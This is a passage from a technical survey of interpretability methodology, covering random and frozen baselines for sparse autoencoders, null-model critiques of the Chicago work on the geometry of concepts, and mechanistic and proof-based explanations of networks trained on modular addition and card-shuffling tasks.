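They added the third after noticing that improvement in an SAE's reconstruction slows early in training, when most of its directions are still close to where they started. If an SAE works by finding the model's features, it should clearly beat all three baselines.

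In the paper's headline comparison, the best random baseline performed about as well as a fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE). The baseline scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and tests how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

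These figures combine the best results of different baselines. For one SAE design (BatchTopK with 160 active items, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B), the separate results were:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

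No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests over three training seeds, two SAE designs and three layers in two language models. The trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAEs and the baselines were equal.

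The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of about 0.6 with something else, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so a soft-frozen item can overlap with a real feature about 30 times as much as a random direction typically would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 items, but this only rules out an exact match. In their results, the freedom to move seems to matter, since the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68 as they raised the required overlap from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, and was 0.56 with completely fixed directions.

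At other layers, the editing test barely distinguished between SAEs. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

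The probing result is more damaging. An SAE has tens of thousands of items, so one of them can line up with a concept by chance, just as some of 10,000 unresponsive neurons will pass a test for French. In *SAEBench*, probes that read the residual stream's own coordinates, without an SAE, scored 0.65 at the same layer. If the two setups are comparable, a trained SAE adds 0.07 to that score and a dictionary of random directions adds 0.04.

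The interpretability result also weakens the reply about single-token items, because some soft-frozen items had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Here the language model was fully trained, so its activations may well have contained such a concept, and the encoder was free to learn when it was present. The result shows that a sensible description doesn't guarantee an accurate direction, but not that the concept was absent from the model's activations.

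Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, later narrowed their claim. Their February 2026 abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 version, they conclude instead that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they offer the frozen baselines as a routine check. They recommend reporting the gap from the baselines on each metric rather than a single pass or fail. This is good advice, though they don't quite follow it in their own headline figures.

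### Explanations as statistical estimates

Comparing against a random transformer tests whether a finding depends on what the model learned, while comparing against a frozen SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the choice of baseline an explicit part of the analysis. The researcher picks a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits, and a family of null models that keep the network's design but destroy the computation in question. Running the same method on the real network and the null models gives the p-value described at the start. The researcher can create null models by, for example, randomizing every weight, shuffling the labels, or applying a random rotation to the activations.

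Some probes pass this test. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on random copies of BERT, unlike the sentiment probes described earlier, but only in the middle layers. Every layer had looked impressive next to a simple baseline. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Its null models kept the trained embeddings, which already carry some geographical information, and randomized the layers above. The trained model's final layers still did clearly better. If the embeddings had been randomized too, the trained model could have done better because of its embeddings alone, and the result would have been little evidence about the later layers.

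*Dead Salmons* calls this kind of comparison a very low bar, since beating a random network doesn't make an explanation the right one. Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as an estimate. The researcher has to specify three things:

- μ, a distribution over the questions the explanation should answer, such as "what happens to the output if this head is ablated?";
- E, the set of explanations under consideration, such as all circuits or all sparse dictionaries;
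- D, a measure of the error between an explanation's answer and the network's.

The best explanation is the e in E with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves this minimum, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the earlier OR-gate network, suppose μ contains only the two ordinary inputs and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The circuits with A alone, B alone and both nodes all have an average error of 0. If μ also includes the two cases in which the researcher forces A or B to 1, and all four cases are equally likely, the errors become 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The task is now identifiable, although the network hasn't changed, because only the circuit with both nodes achieves the minimum.

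Researchers can ask only a limited number of questions in a real study, so they would report a set of explanations that the data can't rule out, much like a confidence interval. If many explanations fit equally well, the set stays large no matter how much data of the same kind they collect. Reporting the set would show the ambiguity that publishing a single circuit or dictionary hides.

The scheme leaves the hardest choice, that of μ, to the researcher. A broad μ distinguishes more explanations but needs far more experiments, and researchers haven't agreed on which questions a dictionary of features should answer. Practitioners can fairly object that the formula doesn't specify what to measure next. But it would have changed the argument over frozen SAEs. If a researcher wants to use a dictionary to predict what happens when one feature is turned up, μ should consist of such interventions.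 The researcher can then treat the trained and frozen dictionaries as rival explanations and compare their errors on those interventions.

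## Case: the geometry of concepts, where safety researchers asked for the null model

Statisticians can also publish a striking result without an adequate null model. In 2024 a group at the University of Chicago proved theorems about how language models arrange concepts and illustrated the theorems with plots. Researchers on LessWrong then asked whether nonsense would produce similar plots.

### What "linear" means

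Victor Veitch, who works in statistics and data science at Chicago, set out to learn whether language models really represent concepts as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, but soon switched to asking what the hypothesis meant, as Veitch (2023) recalled in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by FAR AI. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found researchers using at least three meanings:

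- Pairs of words that differ in one concept differ in the same direction, so going from "king" to "queen" is like going from "man" to "woman".
- A linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations.
- Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They connected these meanings at the model's last step. By then the model has turned the text x into a context vector λ(x), and it also has a fixed output vector γ(y) for every token y. The probability of y is proportional to

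exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all male–female pairs differ in the same direction, that direction works as a probe for gender. Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes these log odds by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). To steer gender without changing the language, v needs a positive product with the male–female difference and a product of zero with the English–French one.

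Park and his co-authors call two concepts causally separable if either can change without changing the other. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English–French and English–Russian are not separable. The US Office of Naval Research and Open Philanthropy funded the work.

### Why the causal inner product is whitening

A claim about right angles needs a way to measure angles, and training doesn't supply one, because the angles can't be identified from the model's behavior. Suppose a context vector λ = (1, 2) and an output vector γ = (3, 1) give a logit of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves this logit at 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 5. Every other logit is also unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. But the output vectors (1, 1) and (1,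 −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is now 0.6.

Park and colleagues therefore chose a causal inner product, which by definition puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles. They proved that, given enough separable concepts, it also makes a concept's probing and steering directions coincide.

To calculate it, they assumed that a randomly drawn word's value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. The researchers had no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

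⟨u, v⟩ = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. We get the same angles by first replacing each output vector with

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

and then measuring angles in the ordinary way. Statisticians call this transformation whitening. It stretches and squeezes the cloud of vectors until it is equally spread out in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.

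The 2023 paper tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using random word pairs as a baseline. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between real word pairs lined up with one another much better than the differences between random pairs did. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a related test, adding the vector did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

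### Categories and hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to concepts like "animal", which has no counterpart in the way "king" has "queen". They require the animal direction to raise the probability of animal words without changing the odds between any two animal words, or between any two words that aren't animals.

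Suppose a direction u does this perfectly. It must then have the same product with "cat" as with "dog", because otherwise moving along it would favor one over the other. With a suitable choice of origin,

u·g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not.

The number b supplies a length, so "animal" gets a full vector, ℓ_animal = b·u, and vectors can be subtracted from one another. The main theorem says that

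- ℓ_animal is at right angles to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal;
- ℓ_animal is at right angles to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal;
- ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant is at right angles to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

The first statement holds because adding ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal to a context vector shifts the odds between mammals and other animals, but not the odds among words that aren't animals. The difference therefore represents which kind of animal the text is about. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between mammals and other animals, so it must be orthogonal to this difference under the causal inner product.

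Park and colleagues define the representation of a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors for its three members. No experiment could refute this, because it is a definition. They also prove that if the model can produce every mix of probabilities over the members, the corners form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

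The theorem assumes that perfect directions exist, but Park and colleagues expect training to produce them only approximately. The theory also treats a concept as a list of single tokens, and it covers the model's final step but not its inner layers.

They tested it on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each in 2,048 dimensions. The concepts were 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. When they estimated a category's vector from 80% of its words, the vector usually separated the remaining 20% clearly from random words. The predicted right angles also appeared, and the noun results held in LLaMA-3-8B. The paper won the top prize at the ICML 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop and was among the 1.8% of submissions selected for a talk at ICLR 2025.

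### Toasters, penguins and submarines

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and Nandi Schoots ran the published code on other words and posted the results on LessWrong. Euan Ong and Neeraj Kayal joined them for a longer version, which became an ICLR 2025 blog post. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, as the post is titled, reports three tests.

One test used five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. In another test, the critics expected words for joy to have negative values on the sadness axis, since the two emotions are opposites, but the words clustered around zero. Finally, the critics replaced Gemma's output vectors with untrained random ones, and the animal categories still formed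 the same shapes.

The plots failed tests against two different null models. Nonsense categories test whether the geometry depends on meaning, and untrained vectors test whether it depends on training, much as random transformers did for SAEs.

The simplices were almost inevitable, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions points almost never line up by accident. One reader worried that a chatbot had written the "random" word lists, which might give them some hidden order. The reader drew words from Gemma's own vocabulary instead and also got simplices, although the points lay closer to the center than the animals had. Another reader noticed that mammal words had helped determine both axes of the original plot of animals and mammals, so those words would score high on both whatever the model had learned.

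### Why whitened vectors end up at right angles

Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a made-up language of six tokens, a to f, and a model with six dimensions. Because there are as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all six output vectors exactly perpendicular. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, we can write them as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on.

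Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The vectors that satisfy the definitions are

ℓ_blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and ℓ_lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with ℓ_blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the theorem's prediction holds for a hierarchy invented just for this example.

This works for categories of any size. In such a space, each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If a parent category has P words, its vector has an inner product of 1/P both with itself and with the average of any subset of those words, so the difference between the two products is always zero.

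Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. The made-up hierarchies should therefore still come out nearly perpendicular, and they did.

Without whitening, the parent–child cosines in Gemma are not close to zero. Park and colleagues present this as a reason to use the causal inner product. We would also expect this result if whitening were creating the right angles, so it doesn't help settle the dispute.

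### The reply and the new baselines

Kiho Park objected on LessWrong that, for the emotions, the critics had plotted joy words against the vectors for sadness and for all emotions without estimating a vector for joy. When the vectors for sadness and joy were both estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68. The theory does not predict a right angle in the second case, because joy is not a kind of sadness.

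A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times what random directions would give, and its positive sign means the vectors for the two opposites are slightly similar. The Chicago group argued by email that this is reasonable, since some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics still worried that nobody could steer a model from sadness to joy by reversing the sadness vector. But in the Chicago theory, the vector for that change is ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness, so a failure to steer with the reversed sadness vector would not contradict the theory.

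Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and version 2 of the paper added them. The added baselines all concern the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent, which the theorem predicts to be zero. The researchers estimated the vectors once from all the words in each category and once from a random 70% of them.

| | All words | Random 70% of each category |
|---|---|---|
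| Trained vectors, true parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Trained vectors, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, true parent | Near 0 | Clearly below 0 |

Park correctly cited the random parents as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result, but this doesn't answer the critics. If ℓ_child and an unrelated ℓ_parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Random parents would therefore fail this test even if every unrelated pair of vectors were perpendicular. The critics' argument depends on the child's words being among the parent's words, and choosing a random parent removes that condition.

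Shuffling assigns each output vector to the wrong word but keeps every child category inside its parent. A child category might effectively contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". With all the words included, these meaningless categories passed as well as the real hierarchy did. The Chicago group's own baseline had reproduced the critics' finding, and an appendix to the revised paper explains it with much the same calculation as the one for bleggs.

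The last column of the table is the informative one. Because the researchers chose 70% of the words separately for each category, some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from those used for "animal". For perpendicular vectors, this shifts the expected cosine to about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child. The cosines for the shuffled vectors fell clearly below zero, but those for the trained vectors stayed close to it. Whitening, high dimension and overlapping word lists can't account for that difference.

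A likely explanation is that animal words have something in common in Gemma, so any large sample of them has nearly the same average. Shuffled words have nothing in common, so their average depends on which ones are in the sample. In another sign of this, the revised paper reports that related categories with few or no shared words, such as siblings in the hierarchy, had similar vectors in the trained model. After shuffling, only categories with shared words did.

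Golechha and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the longer version that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They had shown this for the plots, and the shuffled baseline confirmed it for complete word lists, but it isn't true of the test on 70% of the words, which their post doesn't discuss. Still, that test supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. If each animal word is a shared animal part plus an individual part in a roughly random direction, the individual parts will be nearly perpendicular to the shared one by default. To pass the test, the model has to cluster related words, but it doesn't have to arrange hierarchies in any special way.

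### Hierarchy from word counts

Where might such clusters come from? Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. If P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the frequency with which i and j occur close together, their measure is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

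M is zero if two words appear together only as often as chance would predict. Nava and Wyart found that M falls steadily as the number of steps between two words in WordNet increases. In the curve they fitted, each extra step divides M by about 3.4.

They then asked what this implies for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbors in text. Its vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of M, the patterns that account for most of the variation. An example is a hierarchy with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "tree" and "flower" under "plant". One candidate pattern is positive for the three animal words and negative by the same amounts for the three plant words. "Organism" is equally far from both sides, so their contributions to it cancel, and symmetry also preserves the rest of the pattern.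 A smaller pattern contrasts only "bird" with "fish".

Nava and Wyart prove that broad contrasts come first if M is positive and falls with distance. With their fitted curve, the eigenvalue, which measures a pattern's share of the variation, is about 2.7 for animals against plants and 1.8 for birds against fish. They tested the prediction on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. The main directions in both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled. The match did not depend on whitening.

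Nava and Wyart also repeated the Chicago group's test with 70% of the words. Artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve gave cosines close to zero, as Gemma's vectors did. A model that contains nothing except word counts can therefore pass the one test that had separated the real hierarchy from shuffled words. They conclude that the geometry is real but need not reflect any mechanism learned in training to handle hierarchies.

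Their theory applies directly to word2vec, and they have not extended it to transformer training. They also left out ambiguous words, whose meaning a language model has to work out from context. Co-occurrence is enough to explain the pattern in Gemma's output vectors, but other causes may have contributed.

The strongest results in the Chicago work have the least to do with hierarchy. In LLaMA-2, different male–female word pairs share a common direction, random pairs do not, and adding that direction changes the model's choice of word. Trained output vectors also group words by meaning, well enough that words held out of the estimate can be recognized. The hierarchy theorem remains valid for perfect directions under the causal inner product, but the observed right angles are poor evidence that a model satisfies the theorem's conditions, and the polytopes are not evidence for it.

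Safety researchers would also need the theory to cover more kinds of concepts. Golechha and colleagues point out that no pair of single words captures sycophancy or truthfulness. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, note that the Chicago method can't represent "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, because the name takes more than one token. Their alternative learns a linear map from the child concept at an earlier layer to its parent at a later one. They distinguish recovering or steering a parent concept from the stronger test of whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. For example, a model edited to treat an owl as a fish should also start to treat the owl as having gills, and should still treat it as an animal.

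## Case: modular arithmetic, from reverse engineering to proof

In small arithmetic problems, researchers already know the mathematics of the task and can test a network on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Mechanistic practitioners have come closest to fully explaining a network on these problems, but researchers have also found that a well-tested explanation can still be incomplete.

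### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed generalization grokking.

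The network turned out to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network

1. converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b;
2. combines them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb);
3. scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

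The score is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise. To add 10 and 4 on the 12-hour clock, start with their angles, 300° and 120°. The cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.87 and 0.87. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87, the position of 2 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, one step short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

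Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence:

- **Weights.** The embeddings contain waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The map from the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five.
- **Activations.** Along the directions that this map reads, the MLP's activations match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93–98% of the variance explained.
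- **Neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance.
- **Ablations.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits does serious damage. Removing everything else lowers the loss by 70%.

The last result is especially persuasive because the explanation does the task better than the network it describes. At each point in training, the team also measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve thousands of passes before accuracy jumped, so the network had built the circuit gradually and only later discarded what it had memorized. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measure. They also say that a later account, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, correctly predicted new effects. One is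 "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on less data.

### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They named the algorithm described above the Clock and confirmed it in an ordinary transformer. In a version with attention fixed to be uniform, the numbers still lay on circles, but the network averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles.

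On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 12 and 4 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. This is the Pizza algorithm, named after the slices around each line. It doesn't require the network to multiply its inputs, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the center itself. The score has an extra factor that shows this weakness:

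|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the network with uniform attention, the logits for correct answers depended on a − b. With only one circle kept, the network was right on 32.8% of pairs. With three, it was right on 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits when the researchers isolated one circle at a time. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though the network was not using the Clock. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have mistaken 75% for partial success.

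Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between uniform and ordinary. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a setting closer to ordinary attention. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings. The original explanation was right about its own network but didn't apply to similar networks that were also perfectly accurate.

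### Two accounts of shuffling

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a collection of operations that combine with one another and have inverses. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. For S5, the network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve every such task in the same way. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trigonometric identities in step 2 are matrix multiplication written out. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The trace of the final matrix (the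 sum of its diagonal entries) is largest when the candidate is correct.

Their main S5 network appeared to use two irreducible representations, the basic ones from which all others are built. The traces for these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the more important product matrix, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched only one input had no effect. This result seemed to confirm Nanda's prediction, described earlier, about how a network would learn a group.

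Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values from each input. These values were constant on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that moves card 1 to place 5.

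A neuron can use these blocks to check whether the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves card 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the card it moves to place 5 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. Any other sum means that card 1 ends up somewhere else. The neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Tests for all 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify any shuffle.

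The two groups agreed on much of the data and disagreed about what it meant:

| Observation | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights concentrate on a few representations | The network stores their matrices | This follows from neurons being constant on cosets |
| Logits follow the traces | The network multiplies matrices and takes the trace | The network in effect counts the cosets that the product and the candidate share |
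| The hidden layer contains the product matrix | Yes; they recovered it almost exactly | They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation |

Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would make the logits correlate with the traces, so the correlation couldn't distinguish between the accounts. They also made predictions that don't follow from the matrix account. For instance, a neuron that tests for zero should work better if it stops discarding negative sums. When they replaced each neuron's output with the absolute value of its input, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. In 126 of their 128 S5 networks, removing every neuron that was not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged.

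These tests were serious by the practitioners' standards. They thank Nanda in their acknowledgments for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

### An explanation as a guarantee

Safety researchers then proposed a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. The Alignment Research Center funded the work, and the team included Lawrence Chan, who also co-wrote both the modular-addition paper and the matrix account.

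A proof here is a record of running a program that reads the network's weights and outputs an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Two such programs can be written without understanding the network. One always outputs 0%, and the other runs the network on every input. A good explanation of the network should lead to a program that guarantees close to the true accuracy (a tight bound) with far less computation than running every input (a compact proof).

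Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to assume the unexplained parts of the network take the worst possible values.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
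| Try all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its three paths and check cases with at most three distinct numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, but they also depended on how skillfully the proof was constructed. Without one trick for bounding the sum of two quantities, the last figure fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

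### Neither account was complete

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to the shuffling dispute. They trained 100 networks on S5 and found structure that both earlier teams had missed.

The five cards can be represented by five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a shuffle moves the arrows onto one another exactly as the shuffle moves the cards. Each neuron works with a pair of arrows, one for each input, and uses the matrices of a representation, as the first account claimed. The value it receives from an input depends only on where an arrow lands, so that value is constant on cosets, as the second account claimed. Wu and colleagues proved that an input function with both properties must have this form. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons work together.

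Their program works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the idealized network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. By symmetry this is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so one run is enough.
3. Use the weights to bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

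If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealized network, and the differences between the idealized and real networks can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because most of the other networks got 0%. Many of those networks turned out to lack the structure that the explanation describes. Inspection found 45 networks without it, and the average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

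A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account also gave no useful guarantee because it treats the crucial multiplication step as a black box.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the account into a program. But they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those interventions was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, even though failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

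The new account also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one of S5's representations much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The more common one needs only 5 arrows, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits compact proofs with measuring accuracy and simplicity together. The proofs don't show that an explanation is unique, though, since another idealized network might be just as close to the real one.

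### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why training produces waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived them from one principle in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). They looked for the network with the largest margin on its worst input when the total size of the weights is fixed.

In the simplified network, neurons square their input. A neuron computes (u_a + v_b)² × w_c, where u, v and w are lists of weights for the two inputs and the output. Expanding the square gives the term 2u_a v_b, which provides the multiplication that the trigonometric identities need. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over these frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The limit on weights applies to the squares of the strengths,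 so a neuron contributes more if it uses only one frequency. In suitable units, a neuron with a single frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71 and the total is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71.

The theorem says that in every network with the largest possible margin, each active neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears somewhere. It assumes

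- one hidden layer of squaring neurons, at least 4(p − 1) of them for a prime modulus p (448 for 113);
- training on all pairs of numbers;
- a limit on the weights that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, not the usual squares.

The link to training is also indirect, because an earlier theorem shows that the best solution under a vanishingly small weight penalty has the largest margin, but not that gradient descent finds it. In experiments, however, the networks approached the predicted margin. With neurons of a more ordinary type and the usual penalty, each neuron had about 90% of its strength in one frequency, so the prediction was nearly right even where its assumptions didn't hold.

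But the theorem was wrong about the number of frequencies in the transformer that had inspired it. For a modulus of 113, it requires all 56 frequencies, and the transformer used only five. A second theorem, for groups including S5, shows that each neuron uses a single representation. Both sides of the shuffling dispute had already observed this, so the second theorem couldn't settle how the network combines its neurons.

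McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, narrowed the gap. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learned nearly all the frequencies, but adding a second layer or trainable embeddings reduced the number to a handful. The researchers don't know why. They also proved that for a modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a clear margin. With five frequencies and a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least an 87% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score.

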